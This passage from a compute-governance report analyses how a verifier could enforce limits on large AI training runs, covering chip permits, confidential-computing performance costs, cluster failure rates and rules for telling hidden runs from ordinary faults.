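5. The chip accepts the permit only if this hash matches its own record.

The last step prevents the owner from using a false log to get a permit, because the hash in the permit would not match. This step would also help if someone other than the verifier issued the permits, because the chip would still reject a permit based on the wrong log.

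In the opening case, this would work only if the permit-checking circuits also ran in CC-Off. Even then, the owner could disguise an undeclared run as a declared one, since a complete log may describe a run falsely.

The verifier, or a body it trusts, would hold the permit key. A machine could issue the permits under published rules, so that no official could withhold one for political reasons. But it would sometimes refuse an honest owner because of a faulty log. With 3.5 million renewals a day, a fault in one renewal per million would stop three or four chips a day, and each stopped chip could hold up a job running on thousands of others. A short grace period would help, as long as it stayed within the limits in the table.

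### What confidential mode costs

If the rule required confidential mode itself, owners would have to accept its effect on performance. The most detailed figures are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran each test with the mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in showing small effects, though their paper also reports some large ones.

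| Work | Model | GPUs | Loss with the mode on | Time with the mode off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% of throughput | 5.48 → 8.28 ms per token |
| Inference, overlap off | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 1.7–2.8% of throughput | 21.81 → 22.17 ms per token |
| Inference, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Usually about 1% of throughput or less, 6.5% at worst | – |
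| Inference, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 4 | 1.5% of throughput | – |
| Inference, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 | 2.8–3.6% of throughput | – |
| Training, 16-bit | 41B model | 8 | Steps take 13% longer | 13.95 → 15.8 s per step |
| Training, 8-bit | 41B model | 8 | Steps take 24% longer | 14.5 → 18.0 s per step |
| Training, mixture of experts | 43B model | 8 | Steps take 11% longer | 2.16 → 2.40 s per step |

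Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending a command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, so a model that sends 185 commands per step loses more than two milliseconds per step. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and sending them as a bundle.

Standard inference software was also slower in confidential mode. Normally, a GPU starts its next step while it copies the last result to the host, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of this delay by moving the copying to a separate thread, a change that was not yet standard in common inference programs. In the Nemotron test, the model's design prevented the GPU from overlapping the copy with its next step in either mode, so confidential mode added less delay.

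Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slowed the most common group exchanges by about 10%, which explains why training loses more than inference. The loss also depends on the length of the answers. The eight-GPU MiniMax figure is for answers of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). In a separate set of runs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens.

Asad and Grunseid report an overall training slowdown of 10–13%, excluding the 8-bit result. At 13%, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips would take about 33 days. But the benchmark covered only one server, and large runs use many. Confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory that large clusters rely on, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this slows a large training run, and it could be the largest source of delay. A newer standard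 for connecting devices securely to a virtual machine may eventually bring direct transfers back, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not support it yet.

Results from the previous generation were worse. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, used one H100 to serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, swapping them in and out of memory. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, and latency was 20–30% lower. With a 40-second deadline for each request, the GPU met about 70% of deadlines with the mode off and 50% with it on. They attribute the difference mainly to the encryption needed to load each model, so the difference would be smaller for a server that kept one model in memory. The H200 on which Schambach and colleagues measured 35–63% overhead is from the same generation.

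This overhead comes from encryption, so measurement without encryption should add much less. Recording the accelerator's work would still take some time, but nobody has built such a mode and measured how much.

### What owners would lose

Owners who could use only confidential mode would find it harder to improve their software. NVIDIA's profiler still runs in that mode but doesn't record GPU activity. The usual tool for timing GPU work becomes unreliable and can return negative times. Some programs use those times to choose the fastest way to do a calculation, so they may choose a slower one.

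The benchmark shows why developers need the other modes. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a GPU debug mode to see how long each command took. Without it, they would have had much more trouble finding the causes of the confidential-mode slowdown that their changes removed.

Faults would be harder to diagnose too. The researchers found that earlier jobs could leave a GPU working slowly while it appeared fully busy. In one early test, they measured a 16% loss for a job whose real loss was 2%. They solved this by restarting the machine before each test, but an engineer without profilers might spend days looking for a bug in the program.

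Older inference programs without the fix would also lose a third or more of their speed. Some older programs use a feature of NVIDIA's switches that sends the same data to several GPUs at once. Confidential mode blocks this feature, so those programs would need a slower alternative. A mode that measured work without hiding it could avoid most of these losses, because the owner could still read the counters and use its ordinary tools.

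### Keeping developer tools on a few machines

A rule could let owners keep developer-tools mode on a few declared machines. A forbidden run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 800 chips for a year, so 64 chips in developer-tools mode could do only about 8% of it in that time.

The limit has to be a fixed number of chips rather than a share of the fleet. One percent of 10,000 chips is 100, which is safe, but one percent of a million is 10,000, which could finish the run in a month. Keeping the declared machines in a separate room with no fast connection to the rest of the fleet would also make it harder to combine them with other chips. The declared machines would be few enough that the verifier could attach current probes to them at little expense.

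Limiting the hours on the whole fleet would work less well. By the earlier calculation, ruling out the run on 100,000 chips would require a limit of under 11 minutes a day, which is too short for most debugging.

But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. For these, the owner could book a session with an inspector present. Two hours on 10,000 chips would allow about 3×10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the forbidden run. If the chips already used permits, the session's permit could name the chips and the mode, and expire when the session ended.

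### Chips already in use

A manufacturer can change the firmware of chips it has already sold, but not their circuits. New firmware could perhaps prevent an existing GPU from starting in CC-Off, but it could not add security blocks, a built-in licensing key or a work counter that runs in every mode. Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he assesses.

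An owner who wants to keep the old modes can also refuse to install an update. Fleet Intelligence would not help, because its monitoring program only reads data and cannot change the machine. It also covers only part of the market. NVIDIA says the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is about 2.5% of the number of data-centre GPUs the company shipped in 2023 alone.

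The verifier could still make the update a condition of an agreement and reject any report that shows an older version. This would work for chips the verifier knows about, if their owners want to stay in the agreement. But an owner could keep other chips on the old firmware and leave them off the register.

### Governments and chip makers in late 2026

The United States has come closest to requiring security functions in AI chips, though its legislation concerns where chips are, not what they compute. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42–0 for a version that required neither tracking technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

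Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act into the annual defence bill. The bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The owner in the opening case could satisfy either requirement, because its GPUs never left the building.

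Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose a bill next year that may go further. It would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, and each chip to check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This resembles offline licensing, but nothing in the article suggests that owners would have to hand over records of their work.

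In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House supported exploring location checks, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. By 11 November 2026, the administration had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Both statements appear in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster's account is the only evidence of what NVIDIA told him, because he has nothing in writing and the company did not respond to requests for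 comment.

When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it described the software as optional and said it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). But on 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. It has not said how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

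### Objections to remote shutdown and surveillance

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against kill switches, calling one built into hardware "an open invitation for disaster" and comparing it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It rejected the comparison with find-my-phone services because phone users choose whether to turn those on. It also pointed to the failure of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages. Export Compliance Daily's *nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports these arguments.

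The objection is strongest against a chip that obeys a remote command to stop, because anyone who stole the key could shut down other people's computers. With offline licensing, a thief who had the key could issue permits to anyone, which would ruin the control system, but could not cancel permits that chips had already accepted. A chip with a permanent measured mode has no off switch for a thief to use.

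Offline licensing still gives the licensor the power that NVIDIA objects to, because refusing to renew a permit eventually stops the chip. An owner could ask for a reserve of permits to protect itself from political pressure or a broken licensing service. But a 30-day reserve for 100,000 chips would be enough for about ten forbidden runs, so protecting the owner this way weakens the verifier's protection against the owner.

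Owners may also see compulsory monitoring as surveillance. NVIDIA says its monitoring program collects only data about the machines, and it has published the code so customers can check. A foreign customer may still object, because the results go to an American company that will use them in US government audits. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval to buy GPUs.

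Customers may accept the service partly because it requires so little of them. Apart from the GPU's signed measurements, it relies on telemetry that the owner's host could falsify.

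## How can a verifier tell a hidden run from an ordinary restart?

Chips in large clusters go offline every day for ordinary reasons, such as a failed memory module or an engineer rebooting a server. The verifier then sees the same missed reply or extra reset that switching a chip to CC-Off would cause. To judge whether one of these events is suspicious, the verifier needs to know how often they happen in clusters with honest operators.

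### How often honest clusters fail

The best recent figure comes from Meta. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, classified 678 interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The average was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78% of them. With eight GPUs to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, so a compliant owner should expect

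2.3 × 1.25 × 30 ≈ 86 interruptions a month.

Figures from other clusters are of the same order. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two training runs on 9,600 GPUs. The second run had more incidents per month. It trained a mixture-of-experts model, a newer design that needed more custom code. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller Korean cluster, which had only 17 recorded failures. The oldest figure in the table is from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

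| Cluster | Published figure | Equivalent for 10,000 chips in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 86 |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 240 |
| ByteDance, first run | 155 incidents in three months, without planned code changes | 54 |
| ByteDance, second run | 94 incidents in one month, without planned code changes | 98 |
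| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 184 |
| Meta's Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 142 |

The number of resets depends on how the owner restarts the job. If the owner resets only the faulty server, 86 interruptions cause about 690 chip resets a month. If the owner shuts down and restarts every virtual machine, all 10,000 GPUs reset each time, for a total of about 860,000. The owner can avoid most of these resets by keeping the driver loaded on healthy servers. Owners already have a commercial reason to do something similar, because Wan and colleagues found that updating a job in place was up to 11 times faster than rescheduling it from scratch.

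The number of missed replies also depends on how often the verifier sends challenges. If each fault takes one server offline for three hours, the verifier would miss about 86 replies a month with one random challenge per chip per day, and about 1.5 million with a ping every five seconds.

Treating every interruption as a possible violation would require many inspectors. If two inspectors spent a day on each, 86 interruptions would take 172 inspector-days, or the full-time work of eight or nine people. For a million chips, the verifier would need about 860 inspectors.

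### What sets a fault apart

A three-day absence is unusual but does not prove that there was a hidden run. Most faults are short, but some last for days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that restoring a failed server took 0.3 hours on average on a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 GPUs. But one recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the GPU. On Lablup's cluster, training resumed after a median of 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did, and the longest delay was 53 hours. In one case, restarts failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, a problem that offline licensing could make more common.

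The number of chips missing at once is more informative. Wan and colleagues say that failures usually hit single machines, and that several machines failing at once is extremely rare. For a job on 1,024 machines, they calculated that four spares would be enough 99% of the time. The main exception is a failed network switch, which in their example takes out 32 machines. Whole clusters also go down occasionally. The Illinois cluster had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, including one after a tornado disturbed the power supply, which is the kind of event a verifier can check without relying on the owner.

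Operators also remove healthy machines on purpose. When ByteDance's software cannot quickly find the source of a fault, it removes a group of machines that work together, typically eight, even though only one or two are faulty. Engineers may then run stress tests on the group for days. On a power meter, a stress test could look much like hidden work, so the verifier should require these machines to keep answering challenges whenever they can.

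Servers can also drop out repeatedly for innocent reasons. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training sessions. Operators kept some servers they suspected of being slow out of the large job by running small jobs on them. One server spent 793 hours of its excluded time running such jobs, so a server's absence from the declared run doesn't show that it was idle. But faults tend to recur on the same few machines and at irregular times. If hundreds of otherwise healthy servers disappear at the same hour every night, a hardware fault is an unlikely cause.

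When an owner blames a reset on a fault, the owner's records should match that fault. NVIDIA's driver gives many faults a numbered code, and Lablup lists which codes call for a GPU reset and which need only a program restart. If the logged code needs only a program restart, the owner should have to explain why the GPU was reset. However, the owner's host writes these logs, so a careful cheater would choose a code that calls for a reset. A replaced GPU is better evidence, because the new one has a different key and the inspector can ask to test the old one.

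Missing records are weaker evidence of cheating because slow servers often produce no fault code. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. According to Wan and colleagues, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the faults that silently corrupt data.

### What fits into scattered faults

Suppose the owner uses genuine faults as cover for a hidden run, and each of the 86 faults a month gives it one eight-GPU server for an hour. The owner would get about 690 chip-hours a month, enough for about 10^21 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would take more than 800 years.

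The timing also doesn't suit a large run, because ordinary synchronised training needs all the chips working at the same time, and if one fails, they all go back to the last saved copy. A server would be missing for about 12% of the month, and two would rarely be missing together. Preparation would also take up much of each hour. Switching modes twice takes about four minutes, and loading a saved model took 33 minutes on average on Lablup's cluster. A hidden job that took as long to load would have 23 minutes left for training.

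Salpekar and colleagues describe a more flexible method. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so that one group could drop out and rejoin while the others continued. A hidden run could use this method to rotate among groups of chips so that none was away for long. But each group in their test had 8,192 GPUs, and a returning group copies the model from one that is still running. Isolated one-server faults would provide neither that many GPUs at once nor a running group to copy from.

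Smaller jobs fit easily into the downtime. On the Illinois cluster, about 70% of GPU jobs used a single GPU, and half of those finished in about ten minutes. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) also reports that model evaluation jobs are short. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In 56 minutes, eight chips could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 220 million tokens. They could also run a forbidden model or test a new training method. Rules for downtime can therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, but not a ban on every use of a particular model.

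### Rules for downtime

The following rules would suit an owner with 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^25 operations. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The owner announces maintenance three days in advance and names the servers, the hours and the reason. The verifier excuses those hours if a power meter shows that the chips were idle.
2. Every other absence counts against a monthly allowance of 24 hours per chip and 36,000 chip-hours for the cluster, which is 0.5% of its capacity.
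3. The owner reports each absence within a day and sends an explanation with records within 14 days. If the verifier accepts it, the hours go back into the allowance.
4. Inspectors check a random sample of the explained absences, examine the removed parts and test the repaired servers.
5. Time that remains unexplained counts as hidden training at 5×10^14 operations a second, the highest speed that earlier calculations assumed.

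Advance notice is reasonable because operators know about some interruptions beforehand, such as scheduled maintenance (*TrainMover*, 2024). An urgent security update may not be able to wait three days, so the owner would need a faster procedure for such updates. An announcement alone doesn't show that maintenance took place, since an owner could announce 36 hours of it and train throughout.

The allowance needs both limits. An owner could use 50 chips for hidden work all month if there were only the cluster limit, or all 10,000 chips for 24 hours (240,000 chip-hours) if there were only the limit per chip. Like the limit on developer-tools machines, the cluster limit should stay at a fixed number as the fleet grows.

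Random inspection deters false explanations without requiring a visit for each fault. If a fifth of the explanations are false, ten random checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the inspector can recognise a false explanation, so the owner must keep removed parts until the inspection period ends.

Under the final rule, missing evidence counts against the owner, but it doesn't show that the owner trained anything. Baker and colleagues point to a similar principle in nuclear non-proliferation, where a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate.

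### One month for two owners

A compliant owner begins the month with a driver update, which takes all 10,000 chips out of service for four hours. The owner announced the update in advance, and the chips' power draw falls from about 7 megawatts to 1, so the verifier excuses all 40,000 chip-hours.

The cluster then has 86 faults. In 70 of them, a server returns after three hours, which uses 1,680 chip-hours. The other 16 servers are away for three days each, which uses 9,216 more. The total of 10,896 chip-hours is well within the cluster's allowance, but each of the 128 chips on those 16 servers exceeds its own 24-hour allowance.

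Fourteen of the 16 servers have replaced parts that match their repair records, so the verifier counts their hours as explained. The last two were slow but produced no fault code. An inspector runs a known job on both, and one is still slow. The other now works normally, so the verifier leaves its 576 chip-hours unexplained and watches for a repeat.

A second owner has the same faults but also hides 5% of its capacity, or 360,000 chip-hours. It could do this by using 500 chips all month or all 10,000 for 72 minutes every night. Every row of the table except the last shows figures from before the verifier returns any hours. The last row leaves out the 14 documented repairs.

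| | Compliant owner | 500 chips hidden all month | All chips hidden 72 minutes a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours absent, without maintenance | 10,896 | 370,896 | 370,896 |
| Missed replies at one random challenge per chip per day | About 450 | About 15,500 | About 15,500 |
| Cluster allowance exceeded | Never | Third day | Third night |
| Chips over the 24-hour limit | 128 | About 630 | All, from the 21st night |
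| Operations charged for unexplained time | 5×10^21 | 6.5×10^23 | 6.5×10^23 |

The owner hiding 500 chips might say that 63 servers had broken, but all 63 would have to fail on the first day and stay broken for the whole month. The number alone is just about believable, because *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, which would be 25 to 63 of the 1,250 servers if those rates refer to servers.

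If the owner spreads the absences over more servers, it has more absences to explain. To pass off 360,000 chip-hours as three-day repairs, it would need 625 repairs, equal to half the number of servers in the cluster, and a removed part to show for each. To pass them off as three-hour faults, it would need 15,000 faults.

The owner might instead say that the 500 chips are spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 5% extra GPUs if recovery took five minutes and 20% if it took 40 minutes. A spare pool of 5% is therefore plausible, although ByteDance allowed for less than half a percent in its calculation. A working spare can wait in confidential mode and answer challenges, so the verifier does not have to decide how many spares are reasonable.

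An owner that kept its hidden work within the 36,000 chip-hours would pass, but it would need about 13 years to finish the forbidden run. Every ordinary fault would also use up some of those chip-hours. These rules would not flag work that the owner hid inside confidential mode, because the chips would never be absent.

### When the explanation is neither good nor bad

The slow server that recovered is an ambiguous finding. Baker and colleagues set out several responses, in roughly increasing order of severity:

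- **Ask for clarification.** Some arms control agreements have a permanent commission where experts from both sides discuss anomalies.
- **Investigate the suspicious area.** The verifier samples more chips, jobs or staff there than it could afford to check everywhere.
- **Use more intrusive methods.** Tests can reveal more than a yes or no, and more people can examine the owner's declarations, beginning with its own employees.
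- **Pause the chips.** In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the owner turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
- **Impose part of a penalty.** A partial or occasional penalty discourages an owner from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a large one.

For one server, the verifier only needs to ask for clarification. The 500 missing chips justify a focused investigation by the third day. The verifier has time for this because the forbidden run would take about 15 months at 5% of capacity.

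The verifier has much less time if 100,000 chips disappear together. They could finish the run in under three days, long before the 14-day deadline for an explanation. The verifier therefore needs an inspector on site the same day, or an agreed right to demand a pause. Stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million at $2 per H100-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. If the chips had disappeared because of a power failure, the owner would probably expect compensation.

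Citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, Baker and colleagues say that a common response to some ambiguous findings in nuclear inspections is to re-establish the facility's physical inventory, which is slow and costly. The closest equivalent in a data centre would be to find every registered chip, check its identity and request a new attestation report. At ten minutes per server, doing this for 10,000 chips would take about 26 inspector-days.

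The recount would reveal chips that the owner had moved elsewhere. It would be less useful against hidden training on site, because a chip is still in the inventory after doing forbidden work, whereas diverted nuclear material is missing. To investigate the missing hours, the verifier would have to go back to the power readings, signed counters and repair records from that time.
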